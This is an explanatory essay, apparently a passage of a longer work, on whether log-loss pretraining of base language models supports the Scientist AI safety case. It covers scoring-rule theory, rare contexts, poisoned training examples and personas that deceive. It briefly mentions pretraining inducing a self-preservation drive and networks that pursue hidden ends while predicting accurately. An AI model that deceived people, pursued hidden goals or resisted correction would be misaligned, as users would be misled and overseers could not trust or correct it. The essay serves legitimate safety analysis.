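# Pretrained language models as evidence about strictly proper training objectives

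## The claim that prediction gives training a precise target

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can use. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes six open models, the five larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At every position in a document, each of those five models therefore produces 250,624 probabilities that sum to one.

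Developers build a language model in stages, and the first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The network processes a document and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it would have given slightly more probability to the token that actually came next. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text. A network with only this kind of training is called a base model.

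Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers now train it to produce the output they want rather than to predict what text came next, using demonstrations, preferences between answers, or rewards. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in a test environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies and trained the merged model on demonstrations.

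The boundary between the two stages is blurrier than this suggests. Between them, the team ran about 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully chosen data, already including records of AI agents at work in the assistant's chat format. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic. So a base model from 2026 has learned to predict a good deal of machine-made text as well as text people wrote. The objective is unchanged, but what the model learns to predict depends on the source of its training text.

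### Continuing a text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the opening of a story to the base model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, which he has quietly been seeking for months. By the end of the model's continuation, David has put his own ambitions first and given her a lukewarm reference, leaving her with little chance of getting the job. The model wrote this because it is a likely way for such a story to continue, not because pretraining rewards betraying a colleague.

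The main way to steer a base model is conditioning, which means supplying a prompt so that the model predicts what follows that particular text. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the prompt for simulating a Reddit user contains no instructions. It consists of the thread's title, the earlier posts with a username before each, and then the name of the user whose reply the researchers want. Conditioning can also produce a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an older method that puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Without such framing, a base model's output can look broken. An explainer from the University of New Mexico compares the base and assistant versions of a model called Ministral-3-8B and says the base version replies oddly because "nobody told it this was a conversation."

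### Log-loss and strict propriety

Pretraining reduces log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Log-loss is a scoring rule, a function that assigns a number to a forecast based on the forecast and what then happened. Statisticians studied scoring rules long before language models, largely for weather forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. For a loss, lower is better, so a strictly proper objective is one whose expected value is lowest only when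 the forecast equals the true probabilities.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the true probability of rain is 70%, and a rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores being better. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under log-loss, where lower is better, the honest forecast has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and 0.76 for one of 90%. Every other forecast also has a higher average loss than the honest one. Modifying a proper score can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the "skill scores" common in meteorology, which rescale a forecaster's score against a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

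Log-loss is one of many strictly proper rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review several, including the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Log-loss differs, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), because it depends only on the probability of the event that occurred. Up to rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, which lets developers score a long document one token at a time. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) concludes that, for language models, the forecast with the best expected score exists and is unique. For a base model, this forecast (hereafter "the optimum") is the set of true conditional probabilities of the text source.

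### The argument from a precise target

Some AI researchers think this uniqueness offers a way around one of the oldest worries in their field. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award.

The argument for this claim starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Nobody knows how to write a function that perfectly separates right from wrong, and a foolproof specification of unacceptable behaviour might have to list exponentially many cases. Human law has the same problem, which is why companies with good lawyers can legally avoid tax. Developers who train a system by reward therefore have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about.

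Optimising a proxy at first improves results on the real goal too, but past some point further optimisation makes them worse. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with what they call an apocryphal story about a nail factory. When the factory's quota was set by number, it made many tiny, useless nails, and when the quota was switched to weight, it made huge, useless ones. A more capable system optimises harder, so on this account the risk grows with capability.

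The target of prediction can be written as a formula. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would generate theories about the world from data and then estimate the probability that a given statement is true. They argue that each query has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the prior (the weight each theory has before the data come in), and that the training objective reaches its global optimum only there. The system then could not choose an answer for its effects on the world. This matters to them because they regard agency, which they define as choosing outputs to bring about preferred outcomes in the world, as the root of the danger from AI.

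The last step in the argument is that more computing power brings the network closer to the single correct answer, so accuracy and safety should rise together. Bengio writes in his *Time* essay, *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, that because fully minimising the objective would give the uniquely correct probabilities, the more computing power Scientist AI gets, "the safer and more accurate it becomes."

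A unique optimum can still be a bad one, as might be the case with a quota for nails by weight. The predictive objective has the further advantage that its designers can say beforehand what its optimum is, and that optimum is something they asked for. The argument therefore assumes that a trained network ends up near the optimum and that a system near the optimum behaves safely. Bengio and colleagues qualify the first assumption themselves, noting that real networks only approximate the optimum and that any answer satisfies the objective when a query assumes something of probability zero.

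### Base models as a test case

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried their proposed inference methods at the scale of frontier AI. Developers have already used next-token prediction at that scale. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, and Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Base models are the largest systems anyone has trained on a strictly proper objective, so they are the obvious place to check whether a precise predictive target makes a system's conduct safe.

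A base model will continue a doctor's careful advice, but it will also continue a swindler's letter or a hostile machine's monologue. Bengio and colleagues write that pretraining covers a vast range of human behaviour, and that a prompt can evoke a persona (a character with traits and aims of its own) that is far from benevolent. They also explain why better calibration would not help. In real text, some people who are asked to "only make true statements" go on to lie, and others are mistaken. A predictor with exactly the right probabilities must therefore give some weight to falsehoods, even when the prompt begins with that request.

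They answer that an ordinary language model estimates which words a person would write, while Scientist AI would estimate whether a statement is true and treat "someone wrote this" as a separate fact to explain. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio adds that standard training can settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well, whereas the proposed objective would spread belief over all of them. A newer version of the safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also relies on separating what people say from what is true. Base models therefore cannot refute the proposal on their own, but they bear on its general premise that a precise predictive target constrains what the trained system does.

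The proponents' remarks about base models seem to conflict. The 2025 paper classes a model of human text as not goal-directed, but adds that someone can still use it in a goal-directed way by putting goals in the prompt and suitable software around the model. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that pretraining on human text itself induces implicit goals, including a drive for self-preservation. "Implicit goals" could mean the goals of characters in the text, in which case the two statements are compatible. It could also mean goals that belong to the network in some stronger sense, in which case a strictly proper objective has failed to prevent agency.

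### Two questions

The puzzle can be split into two questions. The prediction question is whether the objective fixes the model's predictions. The conduct question is whether fixing the predictions would also fix the model's conduct, meaning what it writes or does when someone uses it.

Predicting an event is different from causing it, as with a weather forecast, which does not cause rain. The two are easy to confuse with a language model because its predictions are used to produce text. The software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. If the model predicts that a villain's next line is probably a threat, the software will probably write one. Even if the prediction is excellent, whether the threat is harmless depends on who reads it or on which tools the software has connected to the output.

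The word "fixes" also needs care. Settling the predictions for a given prompt settles the odds of each possible reply, so conduct follows from prediction in that thin sense. But the precise-target argument requires the target to rule out deceptive or hostile conduct across the prompts that people will actually supply.

Few kinds of evidence bear on both questions. Mathematical theory can establish what the optimum is and which prompts it covers, and it can show that a perfect predictor of a source containing lies must sometimes produce lies. Theory cannot establish how close a real network comes to the optimum, so measurements of loss and calibration are also needed. These measurements provide almost no evidence about conduct, and they are usually averages over ordinary text, which can hide large errors on rare prompts.

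Prompting studies observe conduct directly, but nobody knows the true probabilities for a newly invented prompt, so we cannot tell from the text alone whether a hostile continuation is an accurate prediction or a mistake. Pretraining experiments provide stronger evidence because they keep the objective the same and change the documents. If conduct changes as a result, the objective alone did not determine it. It is less clear how far such results apply to finished assistants, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that post-training removed most of the effect that different pretraining text had on its models' personality traits.

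Fine-tuning studies and interpretability studies (which examine a network's internal activity) bear mainly on the conduct question. They can help to show whether the aims in a model's output belong to the characters it writes or to something else in the network. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which is the case. Until someone builds a system like Scientist AI at scale, evidence from base models can be applied to it only by analogy. The strength of that analogy depends on how closely predicting what people write resembles predicting what is true.

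## Theory: what a strictly proper objective fixes and what it leaves open

The argument from a precise target relies on a theorem that can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The theorem determines the best predictions for the contexts it covers, but users can type contexts into a language model that the theorem doesn't cover. It also doesn't constrain how a network arrives at its predictions. More data or computing power narrows some of these gaps, but not all of them.

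### Why log-loss has a single optimum

Take one context, such as a question in a forum post, and consider the token that follows it. Let q(x) be the probability that the text source continues with token x, and let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The model's expected log-loss L is the average of −ln p(x) over the tokens that the source might produce:

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) ln q(x) splits this into two parts:

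L = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It depends only on q, so changing the model cannot reduce it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model. This is the excess loss, or how much worse the model does than the best possible forecast.

The excess loss cannot be negative. For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1, with equality only when u = 1. Setting u = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over the source shows that the average of ln [p(x)/q(x)] is at most Σ p(x) − 1, which is at most zero because the model's probabilities sum to one. This average is the negative of the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p(x) = q(x) for every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the forecast equals the source's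 probabilities.

Gneiting and Raftery generalize this by attaching two quantities to every proper scoring rule: an entropy, which is the best possible expected score, and a divergence, which is the expected score a forecaster loses by stating P when the truth is Q. The divergence is the KL divergence for log-loss and the sum of squared differences between the two sets of probabilities for the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery also define strict propriety relative to a class of distributions. The honest forecast then needs a better expected score only than the other members of the class, and only when the truth is itself a member. For a finite vocabulary, log-loss is strictly proper relative to all distributions over it. The definition assumes that the forecaster can state the true distribution.

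Suppose that "yes" follows a certain question in 70% of texts and "no" follows it in the other 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average log-loss of 0.611 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), which equals the entropy of the answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average log-loss of 0.765 nats, which is 0.154 higher. Log-loss separates these two forecasts because it is strictly proper. The zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster whenever the option it rated most probable occurs, is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives both models the same expected score of 0.7.

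Suppose the question is about a popular myth and the true answer is "no". The calculation is the same, because expected loss depends on how often each answer occurs, not on whether it is true. A model that gave "yes" a probability of only 0.1, as a well-informed person might, would have an expected loss of 1.64 nats, and further training would push that probability back towards 0.7.

The derivation also holds q fixed while p varies, which is reasonable for archived text but not for a forecast that people read and act on.

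### From one token to whole texts

A document's probability is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the document's log-loss is the sum of its token losses. The excess loss for a whole text is likewise the sum of the average KL divergence at each position, where the average is over the contexts that the source itself produces. It is zero only if the model has the right probabilities after every such context.

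*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows that any strictly proper rule can train a model to give whole texts their correct probabilities if developers apply it token by token. This works because multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability for the whole text. But small token errors accumulate. An average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a text of 1,000 tokens. The source's probability for its own texts is then, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the model's.

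The results so far concern expected loss, but training lowers the average loss on a finite sample. Gneiting and Raftery connect the two with an asymptotic argument. If the model can represent the true distribution, then minimising the average loss finds that distribution as the sample grows. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a finite-sample bound, taken from earlier work by Foster and others. Suppose training picks the best of N candidate models on n texts, and one of the candidates matches the source exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the chosen model and the source is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, a bound that does not involve the length of the texts. Hellinger distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

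Rohatgi and colleagues then show that, for any way of grading texts from 0 to 1, the model's average grade falls short of the source's by no more than this Hellinger distance. With a million candidates, a million texts and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 0.006. This guarantee is strong and bears on conduct, but it is relative to the source, so if the grade measures honesty, the model will be about as honest as the text it learned from.

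### The text source is the target

Shao and colleagues describe the goal of language generation as learning the distribution of a given text corpus. A base model's specification therefore consists of both the choice of corpus and the formula for log-loss.

The yes/no example shows how much the choice of training text can matter. Suppose a developer draws text from two collections, and the question is followed by "yes" 90% of the time in the first but only 20% of the time in the second. If five-sevenths of the occurrences come from the first collection, and nothing earlier in the text reveals which collection it came from, the optimal probability for "yes" is 70%. If the occurrences come equally from both, it is 55%. Each mixture has a unique optimum, but log-loss provides no reason to choose one mixture over the other.

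The meaning of "the source" is also not obvious. Most long passages occur only once in a finite corpus, so after most of them the forecast with the lowest loss on that corpus gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed. A model that only memorised its training text would achieve this loss and be useless on anything new. Developers who want a model that works on new text have to treat the corpus as a sample from some wider process, which nobody can write down and strict propriety does not specify. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that propriety is a property of the formula for the score and holds whether or not a true distribution exists.

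The sampling procedure therefore defines the target precisely, but nobody has inspected it. Bengio and colleagues have a different case in mind, where the designers ask for a particular quantity and can say what it is. The designers of a base model can say that the target is "the conditional probabilities of this text", but they cannot list which falsehoods or threats those probabilities include.

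Neither more data nor more computing power removes this limit. More text from the same source brings the model closer to the same target, which includes the source's errors, and text from a different source changes the target.

### Contexts outside the support

The excess loss is an average over the contexts the source produces, so a context it never produces has zero weight. The model can predict anything after such a context without changing the expected loss.

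Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a tiny artificial language whose only sentences are strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" and "aaabbb". An a never comes after a b, so no sentence begins with "abaa", and the source assigns that prompt a probability of zero. The probability of a continuation given "abaa" would be zero divided by zero, so there is no correct forecast. A trained model will still produce a forecast, because the software returns probabilities for any input.

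The researchers trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on this language and then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule. It completed the string with matching numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They then trained two more versions with an additional training signal about such prompts, one with helpful examples and one with poisoned examples. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings, so test loss could not distinguish them, but they differed widely in how often they followed the matching rule on prompts that broke the second rule.

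In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen and colleagues define a general measure of this freedom called extrapolation uncertainty. It is the most that two models from a given class can disagree on any unseen context within a given distance of the training text, if they agree exactly on every training context. It is zero on the training contexts themselves and never decreases as the distance grows. Its size depends on the class of models. A very flexible class might permit complete disagreement one word away from the training text, while a rigid class might permit none.

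More data helps only if a context is missing by chance. No corpus contains every sentence its authors might have written, but a larger sample will eventually include any particular one. Contexts that the source cannot produce stay missing however large the sample, and a developer can cover them only by adding text of another kind, which again means changing the target. More computing power does not change the loss on either kind of context.

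Natural text probably doesn't rule out any string completely, as the artificial language does. People and automated programs type almost anything, so perhaps every string has at least a tiny probability. If so, the theorem applies everywhere, and Reizinger and colleagues accept that the optimum is then unique. But a real model never quite reaches the optimum, and a context with a tiny probability contributes almost as little to the loss as one with zero probability.

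### Rare contexts and small losses

Suppose that a particular continuation has a true probability of 0.01 in some context, and the model gives it 0.5. For concreteness, the continuation might be a threat. The model would then produce threats fifty times as often as the source does. The excess loss in that context is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.637 nats

This assumes that the other continuations keep their relative proportions. If one context in a million is of this kind and the model is perfect in all the others, the average excess loss is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, roughly a millionth of the 0.611 nats that even a perfect forecaster loses on the yes/no question. An evaluator looking at average loss would be unlikely to notice it.

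Conversely, a model whose average excess loss is ε can have an excess as large as ε/f in a kind of context that occurs with frequency f. For an average excess of 0.001 nats and a frequency of one in a million, the upper bound is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. To rule out the error above from the average alone, an evaluator would have to know that the model's average loss was within 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token of the minimum possible.

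More data and computing power help here. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the K2 Team's, a one-in-a-million context appears 15 million times, and training adjusts the model a little each time, so the model could well learn it thoroughly. A one-in-a-trillion context appears about 15 times, and the same mistake there adds only 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ nats to the average loss. Greater scale therefore increases the range of contexts the model has seen often enough, but some contexts are still too rare at any given scale, and a good average loss cannot show that the model handles them well.

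This weakness affects in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations followed by a fourth English word. Reizinger and colleagues consider a text source, a mixture of simple random processes called hidden Markov models, for which other researchers had proved that a perfect predictor learns in context. They then construct a second predictor that is as close to the first as one likes in KL divergence but gets the answer wrong. The two differ only after long prompts made of examples and answers, where the second predictor swaps the probabilities of the two likeliest answers. Any particular long prompt has a probability near zero, so the swap barely raises the log-loss. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that low log-loss does not by itself explain why language models learn in context.

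Users' prompts may also be distributed differently from the training text. A type of prompt that makes up a millionth of the training text might make up a tenth of what people type into a finished product, especially if some of them are trying to provoke a bad answer. An error on that type of prompt would then affect a large share of conversations, even with the training loss close to its minimum.

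### When the model cannot reach the optimum

The guarantee from Rohatgi and colleagues assumed that one of the candidate models was exactly right. Statisticians call a model class misspecified when it contains no such model, and the class of networks of a limited size is probably misspecified for human writing. The result of training then depends on which of the imperfect models has the lowest loss.

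Training with log-loss can select a model much farther from the source than the best model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the class contains a model at a small squared distance ε² from the source, but next-token training selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length of the text, up to a ceiling. One reason is that log-loss is unbounded. A model that is excellent almost everywhere but gives zero probability to a single event that does occur has infinite expected loss, so a mediocre model without that flaw scores better. Such cases can arise even with unlimited data, and no token-by-token objective entirely avoids the growth with length.

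Strictly proper rules all rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. In an example from Du, outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters A and B both have the right mean, but A states a standard deviation of σ, which is too large, and B states 1/σ, which is too small. With σ = 2, the expected log-loss is 1.74 nats for A and 2.23 for B, so log-loss ranks A higher, as does the quadratic score. The continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists often use and which also gives credit for probability placed near the outcome, ranks B higher. The spherical score, also strictly proper, ranks them equally.

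The choice of scoring rule also matters when researchers fit models instead of ranking them. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that different rules lead to different parameter estimates. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin and Loaiza-Maya (2020) find that training a forecaster on a particular score improves its results on that score only if the model is sufficiently compatible with the process that generated the data.

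Shao and colleagues observed a related effect in language models. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with log-loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. The three rules share an optimum, but the models trained with log-loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. The researchers suggest this could be because the rules have different gradients far from the optimum and because the training settings suited log-loss. Yet switching to one of the other two rules for a final period of training improved the models' output, including in language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

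A calculation in the same paper suggests why. Suppose the right forecast gives one token a probability of 0.901 and 99 others 0.001 each, and a model puts all its probability on the first token. The model's log-loss is infinite. Its spherical score, where higher is better, is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011 for the right forecast. Both rules are strictly proper, but the spherical score barely distinguishes a forecast that rules out 99 possible tokens from the right one.

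These results weaken the inference from "the objective has one optimum" to "training has one possible result". A developer who can only get near the optimum has to choose how to measure distance from it, and each scoring rule measures that distance differently.

More data does not solve misspecification, which requires a better class of models. More computing power helps when it is used to train a larger network that can represent the source more closely. Using it to search the same class more cleverly is less promising. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a statistical method that avoids the growth in error with sequence length, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for real models. They also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that even for a simple family of linear models no efficient algorithm can come close to matching it.

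### Identical predictions from different mechanisms

Log-loss depends only on the model's probabilities, so two networks that always give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism over another.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) tested this in a case where the optimum is known exactly. Three small transformers, differing only in their random starting points, learned to predict a four-symbol sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights were almost unrelated.

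Language models show similar variety. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six models of the GPT-2 family on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models, which shared a training recipe and differed only in their random seed, needed two each. With a stricter threshold, those five also differed from one another.

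Their most telling example is a pair of small artificial systems, one with internal feedback loops and one without. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two systems produce identical statistics, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A little internal evidence can therefore support a claim about mechanism better than any amount of behavioural evidence.

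Even when two networks make identical predictions everywhere, the mechanism behind those predictions matters in practice because developers go on to train the network further. Reizinger and colleagues explain that networks with the same predictions can respond differently to the same additional training, because training acts on the weights. This may be relevant to findings that narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour broadly. The mechanism also matters for the question of agency, because a network that computed accurate predictions as a means to some further end would have the same loss as a network that merely computed them. If the first kind is possible, strict propriety does not exclude it.

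Under a mild technical condition, two language models that give exactly the same probabilities in all contexts must have the same final-layer representations (the lists of numbers from which a network computes its probabilities), up to an invertible linear transformation. This isn't guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear transformation makes their representations similar. The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to events with probabilities near zero. Large internal changes can affect only the probabilities of those events, which adds almost nothing to the loss. In experiments with image classifiers,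 "student" networks trained to match a teacher's probabilities copied its predictions without preserving how it represented recognisable concepts.

The evidence on scale is mixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits and several algorithms could account for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations in that work grows dramatically with network size. But Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on synthetic data that wider networks ended up with more similar representations. Larger networks may have more ways to compute the same thing and still tend to settle on similar ones. Either way, a developer cannot tell from a lower loss which mechanism a given network has, so data and computing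 power do not remove this limit. Internal measurements might reveal the mechanism.

### The reply from generalisation

A defender of the precise-target argument can object that this treats every function that fits the data as equally likely, when training does not choose among them at random. Networks extend what they have learned in regular ways, since they would otherwise fail on nearly every new prompt.

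The objection has good support. In the experiment with a's and b's, an untrained network never satisfied the matching rule on the strange prompts, while the trained one often did, although nothing in the loss required it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. They review evidence that neural networks favour simple functions and tend to learn linear relationships before complicated ones. Schiffman also found that the three transformers had similarities despite their unrelated weights. Each relied on a small part of its internal state, three dimensions out of 64. Removing that part reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only that part preserved it. The parts carried almost the same information in all three transformers, with correlations near 0.99.

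But a regular extension can be wrong. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines models trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Two different positions can have the same set of legal next moves, and the models tended to treat such positions alike. On a measure of how sharply a model distinguishes positions, a transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. Grouping positions this way is a sensible shortcut for a network trained to predict the next move, but it loses information about the board.

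The training text affects which extension a network finds. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and others on transformers that can solve a task either by looking up the relevant item by its content or by relying on its position. Only the content lookup continues to work on new kinds of input. The transformers learned it when the training data was diverse and learned the positional shortcut when the data was uniform, with a sharp transition between the two.

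Designers can also build in a bias deliberately. The method of Cen and colleagues randomly alters each prompt, for instance by inserting synonyms, before the model predicts what follows. If every unfamiliar prompt has the same distribution of altered versions as some familiar one, the extrapolation uncertainty drops to zero. The extension is then unique, meaning that all the candidate models agree beyond the training text, but whether their predictions are sensible depends on which prompts the designer has treated as equivalent.

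The theorem does contribute to the defender's reply. Because log-loss is strictly proper, a shortcut that gives the wrong probabilities anywhere on the support has a higher expected loss than the rule that gives the right ones. Wider and more varied text therefore eliminates more shortcuts, and whatever remains has to agree with the source across all of that text. A preference for simple rules then narrows the candidates more, because few simple rules fit a varied source. But candidates that agree on the support have the same expected loss, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. It applied equally to all three kinds of model in the a's and b's experiment, including the poisoned ones. Confidence about how a model will respond to an unusual prompt has to come from what is known about the architecture, the training procedure and the text.

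## Theory: how a predictor of text comes to speak as many characters

The theorem about log-loss takes the source's probabilities as given. For human writing, those probabilities depend heavily on who is writing, and a base model usually has to infer this from the prompt. A single model that predicts correctly can therefore produce a doctor's careful advice after one prompt and a swindler's lies after another.

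### The speaker as a hidden variable

Suppose a text source consists of statements by many speakers, 5% of whom are deceivers. Deceivers state falsehoods 70% of the time. Everyone else does so 2% of the time, by mistake. Nothing in the text labels the speakers, so the type of speaker is a hidden variable, which affects the text without appearing in it. Before any evidence about the speaker comes in, the correct probability that the next statement is false is

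0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.054

Now suppose the prompt contains a line that 60% of deceivers would write at this point, but only 2% of other speakers. It might be a boast about how gullible customers are. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the new probability that the speaker is a deceiver:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 0.612

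Because the line is thirty times likelier to come from a deceiver, it raises that probability from 5% to 61%. The probability that the next statement is false is now

0.612 × 0.70 + 0.388 × 0.02 ≈ 0.44

Minimising log-loss requires this change. A model that stayed at 5.4% after the boast would write more honestly in that context but predict less accurately. Its excess loss there would be about 0.62 nats, and further training would push its estimate up towards 44%.

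The theorem fixes only these probabilities, so a network need not carry out Bayes' rule or store the speaker's type anywhere to reach them.

### Learning about authors from unlabelled text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested whether a network picks up the hidden variable. The experiment used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 such articles, with no information about who wrote each one.

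Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the equal split in the source. A linear classifier could also predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

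Many individual articles are coherent, but the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and so does the network's output as a whole. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about any given proposition. Its text instead expresses the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests.

Andreas describes authors with a standard model from philosophy, in which people have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write. The training text contains only the writing, but the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it help predict it. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

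Andreas also cites an experiment with real text, in which Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

Both results concern simple cases, with three types of author or two kinds of opinion. In more complex cases, models in 2022 often failed at the inference. In one sample in Andreas's paper, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them as a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write both. The theory explains why better prediction should remove such errors, but it doesn't show how far any particular model has progressed in removing them.

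### How sampling turns predictions into conduct

When a model gives a false statement a probability of 44%, the text contains a lie only if the software samples that statement and adds it. The model then bases its next prediction partly on that statement.

In the example, suppose that each speaker's statements are independent once we know the speaker's type. If the first statement drawn after the boast is false, the probability that the speaker is a deceiver rises from 61% to 98%, and the chance that the next statement is false rises from 44% to 69%. If the first statement is true, those probabilities fall to 33% and 24%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of a falsehood is still 44%. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't change the overall rate of falsehoods, but it sorts conversations into mostly dishonest and mostly honest ones, depending partly on an early random draw.

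Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the same process with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start. The chatbot instead generates answers that are consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the user gives up and asks for the object, it names one that fits. If the user then regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if the choice had been fixed from the beginning. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for teaching students that a language model is not looking up its answers. (As Shanahan and colleagues note, a chatbot that writes an object down in a hidden monologue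 can commit to it.)

They apply the same idea to characters. On their account, a base model maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than choosing one role and acting it. They call this distribution a superposition, and each new piece of text narrows it.

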